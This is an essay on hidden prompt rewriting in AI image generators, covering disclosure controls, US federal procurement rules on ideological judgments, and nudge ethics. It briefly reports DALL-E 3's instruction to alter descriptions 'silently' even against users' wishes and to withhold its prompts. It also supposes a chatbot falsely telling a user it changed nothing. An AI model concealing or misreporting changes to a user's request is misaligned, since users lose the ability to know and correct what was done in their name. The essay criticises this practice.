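OpenAI sends the revised prompt to the developer's program in a field called "revised_prompt". If a company builds a greeting-card app on OpenAI's service, the company decides whether to show the revised prompt to the person making the card. Most companies have little reason to show it, since a paragraph about soft light and warm colours would clutter the screen.

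Even developers can miss the field that contains the rewritten prompt. The developer who tested "images of toys" found it only by inspecting the full reply, after another forum member had warned about the rewriting. The prompt "images of ducks" had become a lakeside scene with a "diverse group of ducks". Ordinary users cannot inspect the full reply.

ChatGPT users can ask it what prompt it used, but its answer may omit or invent details, and the instructions that users extracted in 2023 told it not to list or refer to its prompts. Popular AI similarly says that neither a bad picture nor a chatbot's explanation is enough to identify the cause. To give users a reliable record, the app would need to display the text that the software actually sent.

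OpenAI could close much of this gap without new technology, because it already produces the rewritten prompt and sends it to developers. It could put a "show prompt" button under each picture in ChatGPT and require companies that build on its service to offer one too. The button would take up little space, and people who don't care could ignore it.

### Keeping safety edits out of the off switch

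Some rewriting prevents harm, for example by removing a public figure's name or a request for gore. A single switch for all rewriting would let users turn off these protections too. Microsoft's guide describes DALL-E 3 rewriting that added safety guidance and visual detail in the same step, so switching off the added detail could also remove the safety guidance.

Microsoft also had a separate filter that ran after the rewriting step. It checked the prompt and, where applicable, the finished picture, and could block either one. If Microsoft had let people turn off the rewriting, the filter could still have blocked many harmful requests. The main drawback would probably have been more refusals of requests that a rewrite could have made acceptable.

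A better design gives each purpose its own control. The developer could keep safety and copyright edits compulsory, and let users switch off added scenery and added demographics separately. Ideogram has a single switch for Magic Prompt, which can also translate prompts into English, so a Finnish speaker who turns it off to stop unwanted details may lose the translation too.

To build separate controls, a developer has to know which words serve which purpose. The rewriting model could label each addition as it writes, for instance as "lighting", "safety" or "people". Ideogram already returns expanded prompts for its 4.0 model divided into labelled fields, so this kind of structure is practical. The labels would sometimes be wrong, so a developer would have to test them.

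Some edits would also belong under two labels. The prompt "rapist" reportedly gave Google's testers mostly dark-skinned people. A rule that varies ancestry for that prompt is both a demographic correction and a way to avoid a degrading picture, so a developer could reasonably make it compulsory. Replacing a celebrity's name with a job title is a safety edit, but it can also change the person's apparent ancestry. The developer can still show users these edits even if users can't undo them. A message such as "removed a public figure's name" doesn't help anyone get around the filter, because the user already knows which name they typed.

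### What an off switch does to the overall mix

An off switch would weaken the correction, but it wouldn't undo it, as a developer might also fear. The arithmetic is the same as for users who delete the added word. In the firefighter example, women's share falls from 51.5% to 37.0% if 30% of requests come from people who have switched the rule off. Fewer people may switch it off if it is on by default.

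It would be fairer to apply the target only to requests for which the rule is on, and accept whatever total follows, than to make up the difference elsewhere. To reach 51.5% overall when 30% of requests come without the rule, the software would have to draw women in 72% of the remaining pictures. People who had accepted the correction would then get a skewed result because others had rejected it.

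### Making the change easy to notice

Few people read notices, and showing the full revised prompt is a poor way to notify them. Google's guide to the rewriter includes an 18-word request for a painting of a raccoon in a top hat. One of the two rewrites is more than 120 words long and describes the bow tie, the brushstrokes and the shadow. If the request had been for a firefighter and the rewriter had added the word "female", a user could easily have missed it in a paragraph that long.

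A product could show only the additions that describe people. A line under the picture might read "Added: female, about 40", with a button to remove either detail and redraw the picture. The line would appear only when the user hadn't specified those details, so people would be less likely to start ignoring it. A link could open the full rewritten prompt.

A notice can also be useful even if few people read it, because one journalist or researcher who reads a published rule can tell thousands of others that it omits East Asians or has no exception for historical prompts.

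A service could also reveal the effect by showing two pictures, one made from the user's own words and one from the rewrite. Many image generators let the user fix the starting noise with a number called a seed. Ideogram advises people to keep the seed, model and settings the same when they compare prompts, though it warns that the same seed doesn't guarantee the same layout. The comparison would double the cost of a request, so it makes more sense as an option than as the default. A single pair is also little evidence of the overall mix.

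Showing several pictures at once would let users see the range of possible results and pick one. With the 51.5% rule, a set of four independent firefighter pictures would include both men and women about 87% of the time. In Google's raccoon example, each picture had its own rewrite, so the software could easily vary the people within a set. Some recent products have moved away from showing sets. Imagen returned four pictures by default, while the Gemini models that replaced it return one at a time, which leaves users with nothing to compare it with.

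### Asking users what they want

Conversational products can ask users what they want. If someone requests "the crew of a fire engine in 1910", the language model could ask whether they mean a real crew. Margaret Mitchell has proposed that developers build systems to detect whether a request is ambiguous and whether the user wants a historical picture. The software could use such systems to determine when to ask.

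A short prompt leaves dozens of things open, and a person who wants a quick picture for a leaflet would find it tiresome to be asked about them every time. The software therefore needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. Friedrich and colleagues' majority vote on which attributes a prompt leaves open could provide one, if the developer also looked at the disagreements. If nearly all the answers are that a prompt for "a farmer" leaves race open, the software can go ahead without asking, but if the answers are split on "a pope", it should ask whether the user means a real one.

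The way a question is asked also influences the answer. Users may answer differently if "man" comes before "woman" than if the order is reversed, so a developer would need to vary the order and include "no preference". If a user chooses "no preference", the developer still has to pick a default, and so a target distribution, but the user then knows that the software is choosing for them.

Asking users questions doesn't suit every product. OpenAI recommends its direct route for making a single picture from a single prompt, which leaves no turn for a question. The app's developer would have to collect the answer before sending the prompt.

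Saved preferences would spare users from answering the same questions repeatedly. Someone could set "don't add anyone's ancestry unless I mention it" or "vary the people in my pictures". A teacher in Lagos could ask for people who look Nigerian by default. That would be better than having the software guess from American statistics. The developer would still need a rule for everyone who sets nothing.

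Users' preferences should persist between sessions. Ideogram warns that settings in its image app may not survive a reload or a move to another device, and that some options belong to one model and don't carry over to the next. Someone who turned rewriting off last week should therefore check that it is still off. A saved preference can also be applied too broadly. The facts of a particular prompt, and anything the user states in it, should take priority over saved preferences. For example, a saved request for varied people should not change a picture of the 1850s Senate.

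Some companies may not want to store a setting such as "always draw white people", although users can already type those words in every prompt, and OpenAI's stated policy since March 2025 is to follow such requests. These companies could instead offer a neutral setting that controls whether the rewrite adds demographic details or leaves them to the image model.

Until companies offer such controls, users need workarounds. Popular AI suggests approving a concept before the software draws it, and inspecting the rewrite where a product allows it. Asking ChatGPT for a written description first is a reasonable precaution, but it is weaker than an edit box because the software may revise the approved description again before sending it to the image model. An edit overrides the rewrite only if the image model receives the edited text unchanged.

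### When there is no revised prompt to show

Showing users a revised prompt works only if one exists. Newer models may decide more of the picture internally. Google says Gemini 3 Pro Image uses "advanced reasoning" to follow complex instructions, and the model could choose a firefighter's sex during that reasoning without producing a separate prompt.

Google gives developers some access to the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step comes with an encrypted record that developers can't read, and sometimes with a summary. The summary may be empty, particularly for image latents, the numerical form of a picture that a model works on before producing pixels. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Unable to check thoughts with gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, a developer reported that the reasoning didn't appear when they requested only an image, even with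 the setting for it turned on.

A summary is also weaker evidence than a revised prompt. The image model generates the picture from the revised prompt, so any word in it could have affected the result. A summary only describes the reasoning, and it may omit the step that determined the firefighter's sex.

Despite this objection, companies should still disclose the revised prompt where one exists, as it does in OpenAI's current route through a language model and in Ideogram's Magic Prompt. Developers of other models need to disclose the results instead. A company can send the same underspecified prompt many times, count the people in the images and publish the figures, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4o with DALL-E 3.

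The counts would have to be larger than OpenAI's, which used 20 pictures for each prompt. If half the pictures show women, a sample of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The margin falls to about 10 points with 100 pictures and about 5 with 400. Generating a few hundred pictures for each of several common prompts would cost a large company very little. The company should repeat the count whenever it changes the model, and if it uses a diversity instruction, it should publish the figures with the instruction on and off.

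When the model makes a choice internally, users can still override it with a saved preference or by refining the picture in conversation, as Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends. But a user who is happy with either a man or a woman has no reason to ask for a change, and can learn which one the model usually draws only from published counts.

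## US federal rules on undisclosed judgments in AI systems

Companies mostly decide whether users can see or refuse a prompt rewrite, but those that sell AI to the US government now face some rules. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It limits which language models federal agencies may buy, and one clause treats hidden judgments differently from visible ones.

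The order doesn't cover products that companies sell to the public. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so someone who discovers that a consumer app secretly rewrote a prompt can't rely on the order.

### Why historical pictures led to an order

The order's first example is an AI model that drew popes, US founders and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. Trump didn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini's images from February 2024. He attributed the errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, while Google had described them as a tuning mistake.

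The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A diversity instruction could easily fall under that phrase, even if it makes the pictures more realistic. For example, Gupta and Brown's image models drew a smaller share of women as scientists than the US workforce has. A developer who added "female" to some of those prompts would bring the pictures closer to the workforce figures, but would also change how often each sex appears. The order doesn't define when such a change becomes manipulation.

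### A ban with an exception for disclosure

Agencies may buy a language model only if it was developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of them, truth-seeking, requires the model to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when a user asks for factual information or analysis.

The other principle is ideological neutrality. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

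A user who types "a diverse group of firefighters" has prompted the judgment, so the developer may follow it. The words "readily accessible" also let a developer build in a judgment that nobody requested, provided that users can easily find it. Adding the same words to the same prompt would therefore violate this clause only if the developer hid the rule for adding them.

Trump also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The clause is therefore partly a disclosure rule.

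The exception also covers judgments that users can find without prompting for them, which is easy to overlook. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a guide for contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, leaves this out and summarizes the exception as "unless the user so prompts."

The word "intentionally" also matters, because skew that a model picks up from its training data is not an intentional judgment, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. A developer who knows that the model draws almost everyone as white and leaves it alone can argue that this complies, which is harder to argue for a developer who corrects the skew without disclosing it.

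### What vendors have to supply

OMB director Russell Vought (2025) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. He told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones.

Agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, and resources such as tutorials. The vendor must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies don't have to ask for the system prompt. The DALL-E 3 system card would probably have met the card requirement, even though it didn't include the diversity rule.

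If the planned use calls for more detail, for instance because the public will use the model, an agency can also ask for system prompts, bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, and details of training that affects factual accuracy. If a reseller has added its own system prompt or fine-tuning to another company's model, the agency can ask about that too.

For changes made during a contract, Vought advised agencies only to consider requiring updated disclosures. A vendor that added a diversity instruction six months after the sale might therefore not have to report it, depending on the contract.

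The optional items also include features that show where an output came from. A label marking a picture as AI-made might qualify, but it wouldn't show that software had changed the user's request.

Vought's memo is less strict about image generators. Agencies that buy them should use the memo "where practicable" to shape their documentation requirements. Crowell & Moring call this flexibility notable because Trump had complained specifically about images.

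However, Vought also required agencies to request information about language models built into other software they buy. This seems to include models that rewrite prompts, so an agency should ask about the part of an image generator that adds words about people, even if it asks little about the part that draws the image.

The memo exempts national security systems and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences, although agencies should still check these before using them.

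Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. According to Crowell & Moring, the memo doesn't ban any particular model. They add that a vendor that breaks an important contract term could lose the contract or face liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

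### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can use, spent much of 2026 developing a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments but omitted the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find. Under that wording, publishing a diversity instruction would not have made it acceptable.

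Yet the same draft could have exposed more prompt rewriting than the order does. It required systems that used intermediate processing, such as reasoning or retrieval, to summarize the steps between input and output and make the summary visible to the government, in the user interface where applicable. Rewriting a prompt is arguably one of those steps.

GSA published a new draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes it as stricter about neutrality. The new draft required contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, while the March draft had required only "commercial efforts".

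GSA no longer named DEI, but it listed ways ideological content could enter a system, including fine-tuning and system prompts. A vendor could not have avoided the ban by training a rewriting model on examples instead of giving it written instructions, as Google reportedly did with Gemini. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new protections for vendors, including written notice and a chance to fix a violation before they had to pay for removing the system.

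GSA received more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of contractors who argued that companies offering other firms' models can't guarantee neutrality or force those firms to disclose intermediate steps. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The software trade association BSA, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, said that implementing the principles was infeasible. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed tests of its own. The request is fair because a vendor can't show that it meets a standard it hasn't seen. The June draft would have required GSA to reveal its tests only when it penalized a vendor for bias.

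GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, effective 19 October, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

GSA's AI acquisition policy for new contracts is much milder than the drafts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for factual information. If GSA ends a contract over a violation, the vendor is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the affected order's value.

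GSA kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias. Whether a new diversity instruction materially increases bias depends on whether bias is measured against an even split or the real workforce.

The clause covers chatbots, document tools and other products in which a language model is "a material feature", according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It probably covers an image generator inside a chatbot. Coverage is less certain for a standalone generator with a hidden rewriting step, since the vendor could argue that customers pay for the pictures, not the language model.

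The final clause also fits poorly with the order, which requires agencies to include the principles in every new contract for a language model. An agency that relies on GSA's clause may need to add its own terms.

### A request for "a group of nurses"

Suppose a federal health agency buys an image tool for its leaflets. An employee types "a group of nurses", and the tool's language model adds several ancestries to the prompt.

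The truth-seeking principle probably doesn't apply, because the employee isn't asking for factual information. It might apply to the prompt "the nurses at a US Army hospital in 1944". Only the neutrality principle has an exception for accessible judgments, so disclosing the rule wouldn't excuse an inaccurate picture of that hospital.

For the ordinary request, the main question is whether varied ancestry is an ideological judgment. An agency could point to the phrase about manipulating racial representation. The vendor could reply that it had matched the actual nursing workforce, which makes the choice factual. The order sets no target distribution, so it doesn't settle the dispute. If the choice does count as ideological, these are the likely results under the clause on encoded judgments:

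| What the vendor does | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| Adds the ancestries without telling anyone | No |
| Tells employees only that it improves prompts | Probably not, since they can't find the judgment |
| Gives the system prompt to the agency's purchasing office | Unclear |
| Shows employees the rule or the added words | Yes |
| Adds ancestries only when an employee asks for variety | Yes |
| Removes the instruction and leaves the model's own skew | Probably, since the skew isn't intentional |

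The purchasing-office case is unclear because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt but doesn't specify who must receive it. The exception refers to the "end user", who here is the employee typing the request. If the purchasing office keeps the document in its files, the employee can't readily find it. Patients who read the leaflet are not users of the tool, so nobody has to disclose the prompt to them.

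Even a vendor that shows employees every added word takes some risk, because the ban on manipulating responses has no exception. The better reading is that disclosure is enough, because otherwise the separate exception for disclosed judgments would achieve very little and letting vendors comply through transparency would make no sense. But a vendor could lose its contract if an agency disagreed.

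A vendor would be safer deleting the instruction, even if the tool then drew nearly every nurse as a white woman. The order therefore gives vendors at least as much reason to remove a correction as to disclose it.

GSA's final clause no longer expressly bans encoded judgments, so a hidden rule might not violate it. But the agency could classify the varied ancestries as "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the tool. Disclosing the rule might not help, because the employee would see the added word but still not have asked for it.

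### Hidden agendas or government pressure?

The White House justifies the order by arguing that Americans will increasingly learn from AI, and that agendas built into a model can distort its output. This argument is persuasive for hidden rewriting, because an employee can't correct for a judgment that nobody can see. It also doesn't depend on opposing diversity, since a vendor that secretly instructed its tool to draw only white nurses would violate the same clause.

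But DEI is the only ideology that the order names, and Trump's description of it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Vendors therefore have more reason to fear a complaint about a diversity instruction than about most other judgments. This may also affect people outside government. Crowell & Moring note that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its conditions can influence how companies develop their products.

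Several critics welcomed GSA's decision to cut most of the neutrality language but still worry about what remains. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks the changes reflect how technically and contractually "unworkable" the requirement is (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could apply the label to content they dislike and refuse to work with the model's vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks even the wording on accuracy and objectivity leaves officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than the earlier drafts.

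The critics are right that neutrality needs a definition. An agency that tests image tools for neutrality has to choose its own target distribution, and under GSA's clause the vendor may not know what that target is.

Disclosure is easier to check, because an agency can see whether employees have access to a rule without deciding whether the rule is fair. Under the order, someone must still decide which judgments are ideological. An agency could avoid that decision by asking vendors to show employees every description of a person that the software adds to a prompt, whatever the reason.

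## When rewriting a request without asking is legitimate

The federal rules tell agencies what they may buy. They leave open whether a company wrongs an ordinary user by changing a request without asking. The best argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. If a request leaves a person's sex or ancestry open, a realistic picture still has to show someone of some sex and ancestry.
2. No way of filling that gap is neutral.
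3. Skewed pictures harm people other than the user, because they influence who viewers think belongs in a job.
4. Anyone who has to choose between options may choose the one that does less harm.

A developer may therefore fill the gap more fairly than the model would, and rewriting is a cheap way to do it.

### Who has to fill the gap

The gap is real, but the developer doesn't have to fill it. The software could ask the user, or show several different people and let the user pick. Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularized nudges with the economist Richard Thaler in their 2008 book *Nudge*, thinks society can't do without defaults and asks what it would mean to forbid hospitals or banks to use them. But he and Thaler have argued for active choice in some settings, such as organ donation.

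The software can't ask about every missing detail, so most of them need a default. But sex and ancestry are the details people argue about, so asking about them is more worthwhile than asking about the colour of a helmet.

Some requests only look open. "German soldiers in 1943" doesn't mention race, but history has already filled most of that gap.

### Whether any option is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein argued that because no design is neutral, opposition to nudges is "a literal non-starter". Hansen and Jespersen (2013) reply in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that arranging a setting to influence people is different from a setting influencing them by accident. They point out that people's eventual deaths don't justify killing them. Someone who intervenes on purpose takes on responsibilities that accidental influence doesn't create.

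This is a good reply, but it doesn't excuse the model's own skew. A developer who has read the audits and releases the model unchanged has chosen to keep the skew and has to justify that choice, as does a developer who corrects it.

Hansen and Jespersen also think that some designs are relatively neutral, such as a ballot that lists the candidates in random order. An image generator can't randomize ancestry in the same neutral way. Election officials shuffle a fixed list of candidates, but a developer has to choose which groups to list, and that choice changes every group's share.

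### Harm to other people

Brief experiments provide modest evidence that skewed pictures change people's minds. A single picture has almost no effect, so the argument depends on the combined effect of millions.

The case for rewriting also depends on other people seeing the pictures. Someone who makes a birthday card for one friend isn't teaching the public anything about firefighters, but a general rule changes that card too. Such a rule may still be reasonable because the developer can't tell in advance which pictures users will publish, but the person making the card has a good claim to an exemption.

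### From choosing a default to hiding it

Even if all four premises are true, they justify only the choice of a default, not hiding it. A developer can fairly fill in details the request leaves out and also tell people that it does so. The disclosure experiments give little reason to fear that telling people would stop the correction from working.

The premises also don't justify changing anything the user did specify, because the software has no missing detail to fill in. When Adobe Firefly generated a Black woman in response to a request for an old white man, it didn't need to choose the person's race or gender, since the request specified both.

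People don't expect this much openness from human artists. An illustrator with a commission for "a firefighter" may draw a woman because she is tired of drawing men, and few clients would call that manipulation. But the client knows that illustrators make such choices and can ask her about them, while DALL-E 2's users had reason to think the model was working from their own words. Her choices also affect only her own clients, but a rule in a popular generator affects millions of people. If users came to think of image generators as they think of illustrators, hidden rewriting of open requests would be less troubling.

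### Is a hidden rewrite a nudge?

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai (2013) supplies one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. An influence is easily resistible if people can become aware of the pressure, can hold back from what it prompts them to do, and aren't in circumstances that make either hard. For a policy that affects many people, he applies the test to an average member of the group, so it isn't enough that a few experts can resist.

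A novelist and a teacher might both use a generator that adds "female" to half of all requests for a firefighter. The novelist's character is a man, so he types "a male firefighter" and the rule doesn't affect him. The teacher types "a firefighter" for a slide, gets a woman, and assumes that the model draws firefighters that way. She could also have typed "male" to override the rule, but she doesn't know the rule exists.

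De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent. One of their cases is a driver's licence form that registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box. An applicant can tick it without knowing why somebody designed the form that way. The same is true of the novelist, who can avoid the rule without having heard of it.

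However, the applicant at least sees a box, while the teacher has nothing equivalent. Saghai holds that an influence isn't easily resistible if it works by concealing material information. By that standard, the rule isn't a nudge for the teacher if she would have minded it.

If she wouldn't have minded, the test doesn't apply. Saghai defines resistance as opposing something one doesn't want, so a person with no preference has nothing to resist. He calls influencing such a person "shaping" rather than nudging, though he adds that it isn't necessarily wrong. Many people who ask for a firefighter are probably in this position.

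More basically, rewriting doesn't seem to be a nudge, because a nudge works through the person's own thinking and a hidden rewrite doesn't. When a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, more customers choose to pick it up. A hidden rewrite is more like a waiter changing an order on the way to the kitchen. Choosing cheese may be fine if the customer asked only for "a sandwich", since the waiter has to tell the kitchen something, but it isn't fine if the customer asked for ham.

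The ethics of nudging is still useful here because it deals with better-informed people who influence others without their full knowledge. If a hidden nudge needs justification even though it leaves the choice to the people it influences, replacing their request without telling them needs at least as strong a justification.

### Could the company defend the rule in public?

Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. Their practical reason is that exposure would embarrass the government. Their moral reason is that a government with policies it can't defend treats its citizens as tools. They recommend the principle for private organizations too.

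OpenAI's aim in 2022 passes the test of public disclosure, since the company announced it. The details are less certain to pass. The rule that users reported for DALL-E 3 listed white people twice and East Asians not at all, which would have been hard to defend publicly. If OpenAI had published the list, someone would probably have pointed this out within hours.

The principle is weak, however, because a company can satisfy it without disclosing anything, if it would be willing to defend the rule when asked. Thaler and Sunstein themselves wanted a stricter standard for subliminal advertising. They would object to a government using hidden images even if it announced the practice, because people couldn't see or monitor the images.

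### Knowing the rule and spotting the instance

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government provides type interference transparency when it announces that it will use a certain kind of influence. If people can also recognize each use of that influence, they have token interference transparency. Customers can see how a cafeteria has arranged its food, but viewers cannot see a subliminal image in a television programme, even after an announcement.

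He doesn't ask for a sign beside every salad. He thinks it may be enough that a watchful person *could* identify the intention behind each instance and blow the whistle. This is the most plausible defence of giving no notice, and it would excuse much ordinary design.

It doesn't excuse hidden rewriting. Users can't tell from a picture of a female firefighter whether she is there because of a rule. Those who left the text of a sign unfinished in their prompts discovered that DALL-E 2 added words, but not which of their other pictures this had affected. OpenAI's announcement provided at most type transparency, and only in vague terms.

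Bovens wants everyone to be able to watch for hidden influence, partly to protect the minority who never agreed to it. He finds it insufficient that experts with the right equipment can detect subliminal images. A company would be making a similar argument if it said that researchers and journalists watch for prompt rewriting on everyone's behalf. Letting each user open the revised prompt would meet Bovens's standard, even if hardly anyone did.

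In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, Hansen later tightened his definition to require that people be able to work out who designed the influence, as well as its intention and means. This matters for a greeting-card app built on another company's model. A customer who notices an added word still doesn't know whether the app's maker or the model's developer added it, and so doesn't know where to complain.

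### Four kinds of nudge

Hansen and Jespersen divide nudges by two questions. Can people reconstruct the intention and the means? And does the nudge work through reflection, or only through automatic behaviour? Each combination brings different duties:

| Kind of nudge | One of their examples | What the designer owes people |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, works through reflection | "Look right" painted on a London street | Responsibility for a mild disturbance |
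| Transparent, works automatically | A printer that defaults to two-sided | Willingness to defend it in public, and an easy way to complain |
| Hidden, works automatically | Smaller plates in a cafeteria | Active disclosure of the aims and methods, and possibly general consent |
| Hidden, works through reflection | Describing medical risks so as to steer a patient | Explicit consent each time, with rare exceptions |

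A rewrite that the user can see and edit before the model generates the image belongs in the first row. A hidden rewrite for a user who would accept any firefighter is most like the smaller plates. Hansen and Jespersen say an employer who shrinks the plates should tell the staff what it did and why, though they admit this may seem like overkill. Likewise, a developer would have to announce its rewriting rule, not just be willing to defend it.

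Some hidden rewrites come closer to the medical case. Suppose a teacher asks for pictures of US senators from the 1800s, looks carefully at the results, and picks one for a lesson. She has reflected on her choice, but a rule altered the pictures without her knowledge, and parents will blame her for the mistake. Hansen and Jespersen are strictest about this kind of influence because people bear responsibility for a decision that somebody else has steered.

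The scheme was developed mainly for governments. Governments can tax and punish people, and a country is harder to leave than an app, so a company's duties may be lighter. But disclosure takes a company very little effort, so even a light duty is enough to require it.

### Imposing a will, or manipulating

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, philosophers who criticized *Nudge* in 2010, would not accept the model's own skew as an excuse for rewriting a request without asking. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes their argument that even if people's choices would have been just as flawed without interference, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

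They contrast this with persuasion. A persuader may succeed because of a nice smile rather than a good argument, but still has a different aim and attitude. An image generator could also persuade, by telling the user that it draws firefighters almost entirely as men and offering a mixed set. Some users would decline, and the developer would have to accept that.

Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger claim from the same article by Hausman and Welch, that to the extent that nudges try to undermine people's control over their own deliberation, they are at first sight "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion". This seems exaggerated when the request is for a clip-art firefighter, since the user can reject the picture, try again or use another product. Hausman and Welch are right that the problem is that someone else has decided, but how serious it is depends on what the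 decision was about.

Whether hidden rewriting is manipulation depends on the definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Hidden rewriting is covert in this sense for most users.

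Hidden prompt rewriting doesn't target a weakness in how people decide. A user who asks for a picture of a firefighter without specifying a sex has written a normal, short request. Users do believe the software is drawing from their own words, which is the closest thing to a vulnerability, and a developer could exploit that belief. DALL-E 3's reported instruction to change some descriptions "silently", even when users asked for no changes, comes closest to exploiting it.

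Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives reasons not to identify manipulation by hiddenness alone. Someone can manipulate another person openly with a guilt trip, and a patient under anaesthetic is unaware of the nurse's influence although the nurse isn't manipulating them. "Manipulation" therefore seems too strong a word for most hidden rewriting of open requests, though it would suit a chatbot that falsely told a user it had changed nothing.

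### Correcting bias isn't paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and rewriting a request to improve picture quality can count as a mild form of it. Sunstein gives the example of a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. A language model that adds "soft morning light" to a request similarly selects the means to a good picture.

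A diversity instruction is more like a navigation device that sends some drivers on a different route to reduce traffic in a village. The villagers benefit and the drivers may lose nothing, but the company can't say it rerouted the drivers for their own benefit.

Saghai makes a similar point about a default that gives US Medicare patients generic drugs unless they ask for the brand name. The default is mainly meant to contain costs, so concern for the patients can't justify it by itself. Bovens finds nudges more worrying when they benefit society and don't fit what the person wants overall. People who already wanted to save money can later endorse a nudge that helped them do it. A user who wanted a picture for a story may never endorse a change made to improve public attitudes.

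The defence therefore has to be that the correction protects others. Governments justify speed limits and pollution rules the same way, but voters can remove a government. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes critics' worry that inconspicuous nudges escape both individual and democratic control. The worry is greater for a company, because its users never elected it and can't check a rule they haven't seen.

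A more modest defence works better, though it is available only to a company that is open about its policy. A company is entitled to set an editorial policy without putting it to a vote, as a stock-photo agency does when it decides to photograph a wide range of models. The agency's customers can see the catalogue and go elsewhere, and the agency doesn't rewrite their requests. Bovens similarly thinks that people who choose to work for an openly paternalistic company have little to complain about when it rearranges the canteen.

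Bovens adds that people have fewer qualms about a nudge when the problem is urgent. Encouraging people to save is easier to justify where they save very little. By the same reasoning, a developer has a better case for correcting a model that draws almost every scientist as a man than for correcting one whose images are already close to the real workforce.

### Four rival policies

Some people think image generators should show the world as it is. This policy doesn't require anyone to trust a company's moral views, and it gives someone illustrating a news story a plausible picture. But an accurate overall mix can still show most users only the familiar stereotype, because each user sees only a few pictures. If 8% of a model's firefighters are women, as among real American firefighters, a user who makes five pictures has a 66% chance of seeing only men (0.92⁵).

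Others want pictures to show the world as it should be. They can cite the finding by AlDahoul and colleagues that seeing more inclusive faces reduced people's biases. But users disagree about how the world should be, and hopeful pictures can also mislead. A hospital brochure that shows equal numbers of men and women in every surgical team may wrongly suggest that surgery has already fixed its gender imbalance.

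A developer could instead follow the user's likely intent, as the navigation device does. This approach should come first whenever there is good evidence of what the user wants, but often there isn't any. A user who types "a firefighter" may have no preference about the firefighter's sex, and guessing one from the user's name or location could introduce another stereotype. Guessing from what most users expect may reproduce the skew.

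The remaining proposal is to repair the training data instead of rewriting requests. This would also help software that uses the model without any prompt. But the results of AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that balanced data may not be enough. The developer would still need a target distribution.

Data repair is also less visible than rewriting. A developer can show a user the word "female" in a revised prompt, but can't point to the training pictures that made the model draw a woman. If people still mind data repair less, they probably object separately to a company deciding who appears in pictures and to a company altering what they wrote, and data repair removes only the second objection.

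These policies suit different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a prompt refers to real people or events, the output should match the facts unless the user asks for something else. If the context shows what the user wants, the software should follow it. The choice between depicting the world as it is and as it should be matters only for the remaining requests, such as one for an unnamed firefighter in no particular place. Either policy is defensible there, provided that the company says which one it follows.

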